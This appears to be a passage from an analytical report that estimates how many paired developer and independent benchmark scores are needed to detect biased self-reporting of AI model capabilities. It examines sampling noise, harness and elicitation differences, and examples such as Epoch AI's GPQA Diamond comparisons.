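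The estimate also depends on which cases are counted. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, the audit found differences above 5% in only 7.2%. If the differences are normally distributed around zero and each case involves two scores, a rate of 7.2% implies that the differences have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and a rate of 52% implies about 7.8. The required sample grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it is nearly eight times as large at the 52% rate. Neither estimate is specific to dangerous-capability tests, where elicitation is harder and the spread is probably larger.

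A tester has to check each pair of scores closely. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the independent evaluator Vals AI reported 82.0%. The 5.6-point gap is in the direction one would expect on a benchmark that companies advertise, but systems-analysis.ru notes that they used different harnesses. It also attributes much of the rise from Opus 4.6, which had scored 80.8%, to a change in grading. A tester who used the trend in Anthropic's scores as evidence would partly be measuring the change in grading.

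Some pairs of scores that look independent are copies of the same result. Anthropic says in the Fable 5 card that its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own results or from public leaderboards. If a tester used OpenAI's score from an Anthropic table as a reference score, the gap could be exactly zero because both numbers came from OpenAI, and enough such pairs would make any developer look honest.

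Ho and Berg mention independent tests of dangerous capabilities by the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluated five models in May 2024, and by the research organisation RAND, which covered more than 30 in a series of analyses. But in two of the studies they considered, the evaluators did not name the models, so nobody can match the results to a developer's report. As a result, Ho and Berg write, outsiders rarely know how one company's model performs on another company's test, except on saturated public benchmarks.

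*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger survey, but it doesn't fill the gap. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. It covered topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and left out the joint testing reports by organisations such as METR and the AI Security Institute because those deal with other risks, including biosecurity.

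### What the coming years may add

Anthropic's twelve releases in ten months amount to about 14 a year, and OpenAI's eight in 2026 to about nine. With a few from each of the other companies, 25 to 30 new reports a year is a reasonable guess if the recent pace continues. At five obtainable tests per report, those reports would allow 125 to 150 paired comparisons a year. Each comparison would still need someone to pay for the second test and, for the most dangerous subjects, a developer willing to share an unrestricted model.

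*New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers, describes two state laws that make some disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Tests for suspicious patterns near a threshold need that threshold fixed in advance, and published frameworks could do this. But requiring frameworks and incident reports does not by itself produce a second score for any test.

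Outside audits are more promising. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A voluntary White House accord may lead to audits sooner. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

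An auditor could use the unrestricted model and the developer's own harness, which would remove most of the differences that spoil outside comparisons. If six auditors each reran five tests a year and published the results, they would add 30 pairs a year, slightly more than the 25 needed to find a 5-point bias across the industry. The audits would have to cover scores, but an audit can instead check whether a company followed its own procedures, and its results can stay confidential.

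Some useful scores are disappearing from the reports. Anthropic says in the Fable 5 card that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has safeguards in place for models that cross it. Companies have less reason to under-report in those cases, so losing that detail matters less. Anthropic also plans to stop reporting GPQA Diamond, on which Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, because the leading models have saturated it. This loss matters more because GPQA Diamond is one of the few tests with plentiful independent scores.

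## How many paired scores would a comparison with independent results need?

If a developer and an outsider run the same test on the same model in the same way, their scores will still differ a little, because a model doesn't answer every question the same way each time. This is the easiest case for a bias test because only this chance variation can hide a bias, and its size depends mostly on the number of test items.

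### From test items to pairs

If a model gets an item right with probability p, its result on that item has a variance of p(1 − p). At 50% accuracy this is 0.25, the same as for a coin. A score averages the results over m items, which divides the variance by m. Subtracting one independent score from another adds their variances, so:

variance of a gap = 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ m

With 200 items and 50% accuracy, the variance is 2 × 0.25 ÷ 200 = 0.0025. Its square root is 0.05, so the gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 40 items the standard deviation is 11.2 points. Putting these values into the sample-size formula gives the number of pairs needed for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power:

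| Test items | Standard deviation of a gap | Pairs for a 2-point bias | Pairs for a 5-point bias | Pairs for a 10-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 39 | 7 | 2 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 78 | 13 | 4 |
| 40 | 11.2 | 194 | 31 | 8 |

In this easy case, only the total number of items matters. Detecting a 2-point bias takes about 7,700 items from each party, whether they come from 39 tests of 200 items or 194 tests of 40. An outsider with a fixed budget could therefore choose a few large tests over many small ones. This no longer holds if the two parties elicit the model differently, because extra items don't average out a difference in method.

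Scores far from 50% are less noisy. At 90% or 10% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.09 rather than the 0.25 it is at 50%, so detecting a 2-point bias on a 200-item test would take 14 pairs instead of 39.

The table assumes that the tester knows the standard deviation of the gaps. In practice, a tester would usually estimate it from the same gaps, and an estimate from a small sample can be too low by chance. Student's t-test corrects for this by using a higher cut-off. According to NIST's *Section 9. Reference Tables* (2019), the one-sided 5% cut-off rises from 1.645 standard errors in a very large sample to 1.812 in a sample of 11.

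The correction adds only one or two pairs to the entries for 200 and 40 items. The 200-item requirements become 41, 8 and 4 pairs, and the 40-item requirements become 195, 33 and 10. The correction matters most for the smallest samples. A t-test on two pairs would detect a 10-point bias on a 200-item test only about 34% of the time, although two pairs are enough by the simple formula. The tester could avoid the correction by calculating the standard deviation from the number of items, but any other source of noise would then produce false accusations.

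Standard errors from small tests can also mislead when a model fails nearly every task, as models often do on the hardest dangerous-capability tests. The usual estimate substitutes the observed score for p, so a score of 0 out of 40 has a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against error bars based on this estimate for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

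The usual formula gives a score of 0% a standard error of zero. Recommended alternatives include the Wilson interval, which extends from 0% to 8.8% for zero successes in 40 attempts. A tester who simply averages the gaps can mostly ignore this problem, but one who gives more weight to scores with smaller standard errors would give unlimited weight to a score of 0%.

### Why it helps to run the same items

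The formula above assumes that each party drew its own items from a large pool. If both parties run the same items, part of the noise disappears.

Suppose a model always solves 60 items on a 200-item test, never solves another 60, and solves each of the remaining 80 half the time. Its expected score is 50%. Two honest testers will get the same results on the first 120 items, so any gap between their scores must come from the other 80. The standard deviation of the gap is therefore 3.2 points instead of 5, and detecting a 2-point bias would take 16 pairs instead of 39.

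Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits a score's variance into data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's answers to the same question varying between runs. When one model takes the same test twice, the data noise cancels in the difference between its two scores, and only the prediction noise of the two runs remains.

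The size of the saving depends on how many items the model solves only some of the time. Wang found that a simple curve describes the mix of easy and hard items well on many benchmarks. Under that approximation, the variance of the gap between two runs is p(1 − p) ÷ m, half the variance for separately drawn items. At 50% accuracy, the standard deviation falls to 3.5 points for 200 items and 7.9 for 40, and detecting a 2-point bias takes 20 and 97 pairs respectively. If the model had a 50% chance of solving every item, running the same items would save nothing, so the table above gives an upper limit for matched items.

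In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this noise directly. They tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The gap between two single runs would therefore have a standard deviation of 1.0 to 2.5 points, and detecting a 2-point bias would take between two and about ten pairs, before the small-sample correction.

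These measurements agree fairly well with Wang's approximation. Devstral-2, for example, solved about 64% of the tasks with the simpler harness, and the approximation predicts a standard deviation of 2.1 points for its gap. The estimates from the ten runs are 1.6 points at the model's recommended temperature and 2.3 points at temperature zero. Models' answers still varied between runs at temperature zero, a setting meant to make them repeatable, and in some cases the scores varied more than at the recommended temperature.

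In one combination, the lowest of the ten runs was 2.6 points below their average, so publishing only that run would have created a bias of more than 2 points.

Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise, but an outsider can do this only for their own scores, which contribute half the noise. If the developer publishes one run and the outsider averages 16, the variance of the gap between their scores falls by 47%. More runs by the outsider would barely help, since the reduction can't exceed 50%. With 16 runs, Wang's approximation gives 11 pairs of scores to detect a 2-point bias on 200 items at 50% accuracy, instead of 20.

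If the developer also averages its runs, the reduction is much larger. In Miller's example of two different models on 198 questions, raising the number of runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The remaining 7.5 points come mostly from differences in which questions are hard for each model. When both parties test the same model, there are no such differences, and with the same settings the smallest detectable difference is 11.5 points for one run each and 3.6 for ten.

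An outsider can also measure the remaining noise without the developer's help, by running the test several times and recording how often the result on each item changes. This gives a much more precise estimate than measuring how the total score varies between runs. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual questions.

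### Which accuracy is the test about?

Researchers at NIST draw a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. Error bars for generalized accuracy have to be wider, because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report* uses GPQA Diamond to show that the usual error bars are much too wide for measuring benchmark accuracy.

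A bias test normally concerns benchmark accuracy, because the choice of questions affects both parties equally. A tester who uses ordinary published error bars will therefore overestimate the noise and may miss a real bias.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate method called a generalized linear mixed model. It uses results on individual questions to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. When they applied it to 22 leading models on three benchmarks, it often gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

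The method can also show which evaluations would suit a bias test. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether logical statements are valid. Despite the similar averages, the models answered individual table questions more consistently from one attempt to the next. Two honest testers should therefore get closer scores on the table task, which would make a bias there easier to detect.

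This helps only if both parties run the same items. Epoch AI notes that technical difficulties limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23. That 4.6-point range is wider than the smallest bias worth looking for.

Scoring on different samples of items adds more noise to the comparison when the items come in related groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used public results from 129 systems to measure how much a score on 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks depends on which tasks are chosen. The standard deviation was 7.1 points when the tasks were picked at random and 9.0 points when all 40 came from two software projects, which made the score only about as precise as one from 26 random tasks.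 If two parties each drew their own 40 tasks from two projects, the number of pairs needed to detect a 5-point bias would rise from 25 to about 40.

The effect can be much stronger. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qiu found a standard deviation of 2.7 points for 100 problems built from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points for 100 problems built from ten templates, with ten variants of each. A cyber test with 40 challenges built from a few similar programs could have the same weakness. But if both parties run exactly the same items, the grouping affects both scores equally, so it no longer matters much.

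### Epoch AI's eight comparisons

Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison is close to this ideal case. Everyone uses the same 198 multiple-choice questions, and the test needs no complicated tools. The table lists the eight pairs of scores, and the last column gives each gap divided by the standard error of Epoch AI's score.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
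| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

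Epoch AI tested each model separately, using a two-sided test that flags z-scores above 1.96 or below −1.96, and no model came close to either threshold. The largest gaps, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, had a p-value of 0.32, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own and that systematic over-estimation is probably rare.

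The smallest bias that these two-sided tests had 80% power to detect ranged from 5.6 points for Grok 4 to 9.0 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, a true bias of 2 points would have produced a significant result about 11% of the time.

The standard errors are also unsuited to this comparison. Epoch AI calculated them by Miller's method, which treats the 198 questions as a random draw from a larger pool, but the noise from that draw is common to both parties. However, the test leaves out the noise in the developer's own runs because it treats the developer's score as exact.

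The gaps suggest that the first error was larger. The seven gaps other than Mistral's, which is left out for reasons given below, have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, well under the 2 to 3 points that the standard errors would suggest. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark. Wang's approximation predicts a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for the gaps if the developers averaged eight runs each, and 2.1 if they ran the test once. Seven gaps are too few to show how the developers ran it, but the close agreement is what careful testing on the same questions should produce.

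The close agreement could also arise because evaluators adjust their setups to match developers' scores. Epoch AI's account of benchmarking describes evaluators of open models experimenting with outside hosting services and trying to replicate known scores. This is a sensible way to find faults in a setup, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting until the scores match would also hide any real bias in the developer's score. A reference score is fully independent only if the evaluator chooses a method before seeing the developer's score.

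### Pooling the eight gaps

If several developers have a small bias in the same direction, averaging their gaps can reveal it when separate tests cannot. The eight gaps average +0.66 points, with a standard deviation of 1.65. The standard error is 1.65 ÷ √8, or 0.58, so t = 0.66 ÷ 0.58, or about 1.1. The two-sided p-value is 0.29, so the average is not significantly different from zero.

The pooled test is still far more sensitive than the separate ones. With eight gaps and this much spread, a one-sided t-test has 80% power to detect an average bias of about 1.6 points, compared with 5.6 points for the most sensitive separate test. The improvement comes from pooling eight gaps and from using their actual spread instead of Epoch AI's standard errors. If a tester pools the gaps but keeps those standard errors, the standard error of the average is 0.96 points and the detectable bias is about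 2.4 points.

However, pooling tests whether these developers are biased on average, not whether any one of them is. If one of the eight had under-reported by 5 points and the rest were accurate, the average would move by only 0.6 points, and that developer's gap would also increase the spread, making the test less sensitive.

If Mistral Large is left out, the remaining seven developers' scores become significantly higher than Epoch AI's. Mistral Large's figure came from another evaluator, so there is a good case that its gap is no evidence of how Mistral reports its own results. Without it, the average gap rises to +1.14 points, the standard deviation falls to 1.00, and t is about 3.0, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.024.

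Leaving out any other single model gives a t between 0.6 and 1.2, so the finding depends on excluding the Mistral gap, the most negative of the eight. The reason for excluding it is sound and comes from Epoch AI's description of the data. But the p-value of 0.024 is accurate only if the tester would have excluded the gap whatever its value, and nobody can be sure of that after seeing the table. A tester who wanted the opposite conclusion could argue for keeping the gap by pointing out, also correctly, that Mistral had endorsed the figure.

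A different choice of models would change the answer again. Epoch AI also reports a much larger gap for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's figure was 65%, and Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings. The model is not among the eight because the comparison includes only one per developer.

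Adding this gap to the seven raises the average to +2.25 points but lowers t to 1.9, with a p-value of 0.09. The evidence for a positive average weakens even though the new gap is strongly positive, because one extreme value increases the estimated spread more than it increases the average. A tester could defend any of these analyses, so the only real protection is to write down in advance which models count, what qualifies as a developer's own score, and how to treat extreme gaps.

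### Over-reporting on an advertised benchmark

Both versions of the pooled test give evidence against under-reporting. If Epoch AI elicited the models' capabilities as well as their developers did, the data rule out, at 95% confidence, average under-reporting of more than about 0.4 points, even with Mistral included. This limit is surprisingly tight for eight pairs.

It is also weaker evidence of over-reporting than the p-value suggests. A gap of 1.1 points is about two questions out of 198, and honest differences in method could easily produce it. For example, Epoch AI gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format, which is why some older models scored around 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. If leading models lost one answer in a hundred this way, that would explain most of the average gap.

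The other large comparison also found higher scores from developers. SPAR found an average gap of 5.0 points across 194 pairs, enough pairs to put the average clearly above zero (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The project's author, Sam Donahue, lists several reasons for caution, including a selection of model versions that leans towards reasoning models. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project also separates out pairs whose gap is more than three standard deviations from the average for that benchmark, so that data-entry errors do not distort the result. A test for under-reporting would need a different rule, because this one could remove the developer scores suspiciously far below the outsider's that such a test is meant to find.

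Neither comparison is good evidence about dangerous-capability tests, where developers have an incentive to under-report, and combining the two kinds of test could hide under-reporting. If someone added 20 dangerous-capability pairs, each with a gap of −5 points, to the 194 pairs in the SPAR project, the combined average would still be +4.1 points, and the bias test would show significant over-reporting.

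Developers also have little room to exaggerate scores on GPQA Diamond now. GPT-6 Astra has the top score, 96.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, so a developer could exaggerate such a score by at most 3.7 points. Under-reporting would be easy to detect at that level, since the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points.

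The numbers of pairs in the first table are minimums for the tests that matter. The SPAR project's confidence interval implies that its gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Sampling error would produce that much spread on a test with only 40 items, but many of the benchmarks that companies advertise have hundreds. Much of the spread therefore probably comes from differences in how the two parties ran the tests.

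## How far do differences in elicitation raise the number?

If a developer and an outsider use different harnesses, prompts or budgets, their scores will differ even on a test with unlimited questions. A realistic amount of this variation raises the number of score pairs needed to detect a 5-point bias on 200-item tests from 7 to about 31.

### Why more test items stop helping

Differences in elicitation add a second term to the variance of a gap:

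variance of a gap = sampling variance + elicitation variance

The sampling variance is 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ m for m separately drawn items, as in the previous section. The elicitation variance is the square of the elicitation spread, and it doesn't depend on m. For example, if the developer's harness lets a model run code and the outsider's does not, testing more items won't remove the disadvantage to the outsider's model.

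When two parties each run a 200-item test at 50% accuracy, the gap between their scores has a sampling variance of 25 squared percentage points. An elicitation spread of 10 points adds 100, which brings the variance to 125 and the standard deviation to 11.2 points. The gap on a 40-item test that both parties run identically also has a variance of 125, so the larger test is no more informative despite having five times as many items.

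With a 10-point spread, sampling and elicitation contribute equal noise at 50 items per test, and beyond that most of the noise comes from elicitation. This reverses the argument for running a few large tests. If an outsider can use 1,000 items in total, five tests of 200 items could detect an average bias of about 12 points, while 25 tests of 40 items could detect one of about 7.5. The smaller tests do better because they average over 25 differences in elicitation instead of five, provided that those differences are independent.

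### Experiments that hold the model fixed

Running one model in several harnesses can give an estimate of the elicitation spread. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The figures come from a leaderboard kept by Morph, a software vendor. In the standard harness, the scores of six leading models spanned 4.9 points, about half the 9.5-point gap between Opus 4.5's two scores. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for software problems and 34% in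 a general-purpose one.

Such cases probably show larger differences than usual, because people cite the striking ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, testing three models of similar ability on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness gave the model its whole history and did not retry failed tools. The second compressed the history and retried failed tools. The third, full harness did the same, but also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. GLM-5.1 rose from 52.5% in the minimal harness to 65.5% in the full one, GPT-5.4 from 55.0% to 63.5%, and Kimi K2.6 from 52.0% to 60.5%.

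*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used a broader benchmark, whose questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions from two difficulty levels, three times in each of three harnesses. A model's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 4 to 23 points, and by about 12 on average. Starace predicted before collecting the data that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The results did not support this, so the problem may persist as models improve.

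Starace's results also depended on how failed runs were counted. An ordinary software defect caused many runs of Claude Opus 4.7 to fail in two of the harnesses. On the harder questions, the difference between its best and worst harness was 14 points if the failed runs counted as wrong answers and 28 if they were left out. On the easier questions, leaving them out reduced the difference from 13 points to 3. A developer and an outsider who treated failed runs differently could therefore get substantially different results even if neither tested the model badly.

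*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) has the most extensive of these designs. Five open-weight models attempted each of 107 medical tasks three times in each of five harnesses, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks covered clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and completing hospital paperwork in a browser. On average, differences between models explained 58% of the variance in scores, harnesses 12%, and chance variation between runs 18%. The remaining 12% was interaction, meaning that some harnesses suited some models better than others.

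An experiment on τ-bench, where models help simulated users, shows a larger effect but is much weaker evidence. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the benchmark's four harnesses, and one model's score varied by 26.7 points between them. But each score came from a single attempt at 15 tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks. If the harness had no effect and the models passed about half the tasks, chance variation between runs would still make the largest of the three models' ranges about 26 points on average. The researchers warn that the noise is about as large as the differences.

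### From a range to a standard deviation

The sample-size formula requires a standard deviation, but most of these experiments report a range, the difference between the best and worst harnesses' scores. The range tends to grow with the number of harnesses. If scores are normally distributed, it averages 1.69 standard deviations for three harnesses and 2.33 for five.

Starace's average range of 12 points across three harnesses therefore implies a standard deviation of 12 ÷ 1.69, or 7.1 points, for one party's choice of harness. In a bias test, both parties choose a harness. If they choose independently, the variances add, and the gap has a standard deviation of √2 × 7.1, or 10.0 points. Removing the part due to chance variation between attempts would lower the estimate to about 9 points.

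Zhang, Xu and colleagues report an average variance between harnesses of 18.5, which they calculated by dividing by three, the number of harnesses. Because those harnesses are a sample of the ones a tester might use, the divisor should be two, which raises the variance to 27.7. The MedicalHarness estimate uses the three models' scores in the paper's main table, averaged over the four kinds of task. For Epoch AI, the table below assumes a comparison of three harnesses. With five, the estimates for a gap would be 6.7 and 9.1 points.

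| Experiment | Standard deviation for one party's choice | Standard deviation for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, coding | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Starace, general assistance | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5, coding | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Epoch AI, Kimi K2 Thinking, coding | 8.9 | 12.5 |

The gap varies widely between kinds of task, which the averages don't show. In MedicalHarness, the estimated gap is about 3 points on clinical calculations, where scores were low in every harness, and about 19 points on finding facts in patient histories.

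None of these experiments drew its harnesses at random from those that developers and evaluators use. Two professional teams would probably avoid a harness as crude as the minimal one, which would make the gap between their results smaller than in these experiments. But they might also differ in the number of attempts, the time limit or the model's reasoning setting, which would make the gap larger, since the experiments held most of these fixed.

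### Can the effect of the harness be small?

The best evidence that harnesses matter less than models comes from *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran eight models on 54 benchmarks with a total of 6,627 tasks. Each model ran in both Terminus-2, a general-purpose harness, and its developer's own harness (Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's). After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the average effect varied by 45.1 points across models, about five times the 8.7 points across harnesses.

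This seems to contradict Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who found nearly eight times as much variance between harnesses as between models. Most of the disagreement arises because their models were close to equal in ability, while Harbor's ranged from GPT-5 nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both parties in a bias test evaluate the same model, so the tester needs to know how many points the harness changes a score by, rather than either ratio.

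Harbor's average effects also understate how much scores change on individual benchmarks. On the 43 benchmarks outside scientific research, safety and audio, Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly identical average scores in Terminus-2 and Claude Code. But the differences on individual benchmarks had a standard deviation of 6.0 points, with Claude Code ahead by 14.1 points on one and behind by 17.0 on another.

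Occasionally a harness fails badly on one benchmark. On LAB-Bench, which here asks questions about figures from biology papers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9.6% in Terminus-2 and 45.1% in Claude Code. Adding it to the 43 benchmarks raises the standard deviation from 6.0 to 8.0 points. The gap went the other way for Gemini 3.1 Pro on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, where it scored 93.3% in Terminus-2 and 54.0% in Google's own harness. Including USACO raises the standard deviation of Gemini's differences on the software-engineering benchmarks from 6.0 to 11.7 points, which would nearly quadruple the number of pairs needed.

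Some models also depend on their developer's harness much more than others. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points higher on SWE-bench Pro and 27 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in Codex than in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher on SWE-bench Pro and 1 point lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Claude Code than in Terminus-2. An outsider who ran every model in Terminus-2 would get unusually low reference scores for GPT-5.4 on those benchmarks, and could therefore miss considerable under-reporting.

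Elicitation matters much less on simple question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Developers' own scores on that benchmark are also close to Epoch AI's, as the previous section showed.

For tests with tools, an elicitation spread of about 10 points is a reasonable planning value. Most of the estimates above lie between 6 and 13. In the SPAR project, the gaps between real developers and outsiders have a standard deviation of about 11 points, or about 10 after removing a sampling error of 4 points. The June 2026 audit implied only 3 to 8 points, but it covered every kind of benchmark. A tester should consider 5 points for two parties with similar methods and 15 for parties with very different tools or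 budgets.

### The sample sizes

The table assumes 50% accuracy, separately drawn items, and the usual one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The first three columns of results are for 200-item tests, and the last two show how much test length matters for a 5-point bias.

| Elicitation spread | 2-point bias, 200 items | 5-point bias, 200 items | 10-point bias, 200 items | 5-point bias, 40 items | 5-point bias, unlimited items |
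|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 39 | 7 | 2 | 31 | 1 |
| 5 points | 78 | 13 | 4 | 38 | 7 |
| 10 points | 194 | 31 | 8 | 56 | 25 |
| 15 points | 387 | 62 | 16 | 87 | 56 |

For the 10-point spread and a 5-point bias, the bias test needs 31 pairs (6.18 × (25 + 100) ÷ 25 = 30.9, rounded up). It would still need 25 pairs if each evaluation had unlimited items. If both parties ran the same 200 items, as they usually would, the sampling variance would halve under the approximation used earlier for repeated runs, but the bias test would still need 28 pairs.

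If a tester plans for a 10-point spread and collects 31 pairs, but the true spread is 15 points, the test has only about 55% power to detect a 5-point bias. The tester should therefore estimate the spread before deciding how many pairs to collect, using either a small trial or the outsider's own runs in several harnesses.

A test of a single report can detect only a large bias. An outsider can obtain about five of the tests in a typical report. With a 10-point spread, five pairs of 200-item scores could detect only a bias of about 12 points or more, and the correction for small samples raises that threshold. One pair could detect only a bias of about 28 points or more, which is close to the size of the RE-Bench gap. The 180 pairs in the June 2026 audit would fall just short of the 194 needed to detect a 2-point bias, even if they were all independent and came from suitable tests.

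Independence between pairs is a strong assumption. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, about 90% of the variance between harnesses was common to all three models. If a developer always used the full harness and an outsider always used the minimal one, nearly the same difference would appear in every pair, and testing more models would not average it out.

### What unreported settings cost

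If both parties published their settings, a tester could adjust for some of the difference between them. The adjustment would be imperfect because the same harness can help one model much more than another. In the coding experiment, switching from the second harness to the full one raised GLM-5.1's score by 9.0 points, GPT-5.4's by 5.0 and Kimi K2.6's by 1.5.

MedicalHarness gives a rough limit on how much a correction could help. In that study, the harness's average effect and its interaction with the model explained equal shares of the variance. A tester who knew both harnesses and their average effects could correct for the average effect but not the interaction. If the same held for a bias test with a 10-point spread, the correction would reduce the elicitation variance from 100 to 50, and the number of pairs needed to detect a 5-point bias from 31 to 19. Without published settings, the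 tester cannot make even this correction.

Naming the harness is also not enough. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its default setting, medium reasoning effort, and warn that public leaderboards often use extra-high effort. Even the way a tester connects to a model can matter. Epoch AI notes that the AI company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

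The effect of a token limit can depend on another setting. In a second MedicalHarness experiment, the researchers limited each request to 65,536 tokens and switched off one feature of the harness at a time. With summaries of older history switched off, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 runs on browser tasks, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. A report that gave the token limit but did not mention the summaries would leave out the reason for the low score.

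The number of attempts is easier to adjust for. If attempts are independent and a developer publishes how often the model solves each task, an outsider can calculate the score for any number of attempts. The overall score is not enough, because a second attempt raises a score of 50% to 75% if the model solves every task half the time, but doesn't raise it if the model always solves the same half of the tasks.

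Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every score come with a "harness card" listing the tools, the limits on time and steps, how the harness shortens the model's history, when it retries, and how it checks answers. For a bias test, publishing how often the model gave any answer would also help. On two kinds of task in MedicalHarness, harnesses differed by up to 54 percentage points in how often a model produced an answer. On the questions a model answered in every harness, its average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

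A tester with results for each item could reduce the noise by comparing only items that both parties' models answered. But this would also hide under-reporting by a developer that set a short time limit and counted unfinished tasks as failures. The tester should report the comparison both on all items and on only those that both models answered.

### What a common harness would save

If both parties used the same harness with the same settings, the elicitation variance would nearly disappear. On 200-item tests with a 10-point spread, this would cut the number of pairs from 31 to 7 for a 5-point bias and from 194 to 39 for a 2-point bias. The reduction is proportionally larger when both parties also run the same items. In that case, by the same approximation, the number of pairs for a 5-point bias falls from 28 to 4.

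Shi and colleagues' work on Harbor shows how closely two implementations of a benchmark can agree. When they moved a benchmark into this system, they compared the old and new versions using the same model, harness and settings, usually averaging several runs. In 58 comparisons with scores on a percentage scale, the differences had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Most of that spread came from one benchmark on which they ran only ten tasks, and without it the standard deviation is 1.2 points. These differences are far below 10 points, though two separate teams would probably get larger ones, because the project required the versions to agree and reviewers fixed faults along the way.

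A common harness saves some computing costs, but it mainly reduces the number of published scores needed. Harbor's main evaluation cost more than $300,000 for 864 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, or about $350 for three trials of each. At that price, the 24 additional pairs needed without a common harness would cost an outsider about $8,000. Those pairs would also require developers to have published 24 more scores on tests that outsiders can repeat, and such scores are much harder to get than the money. Dangerous-capability tests that need human experts would cost more.

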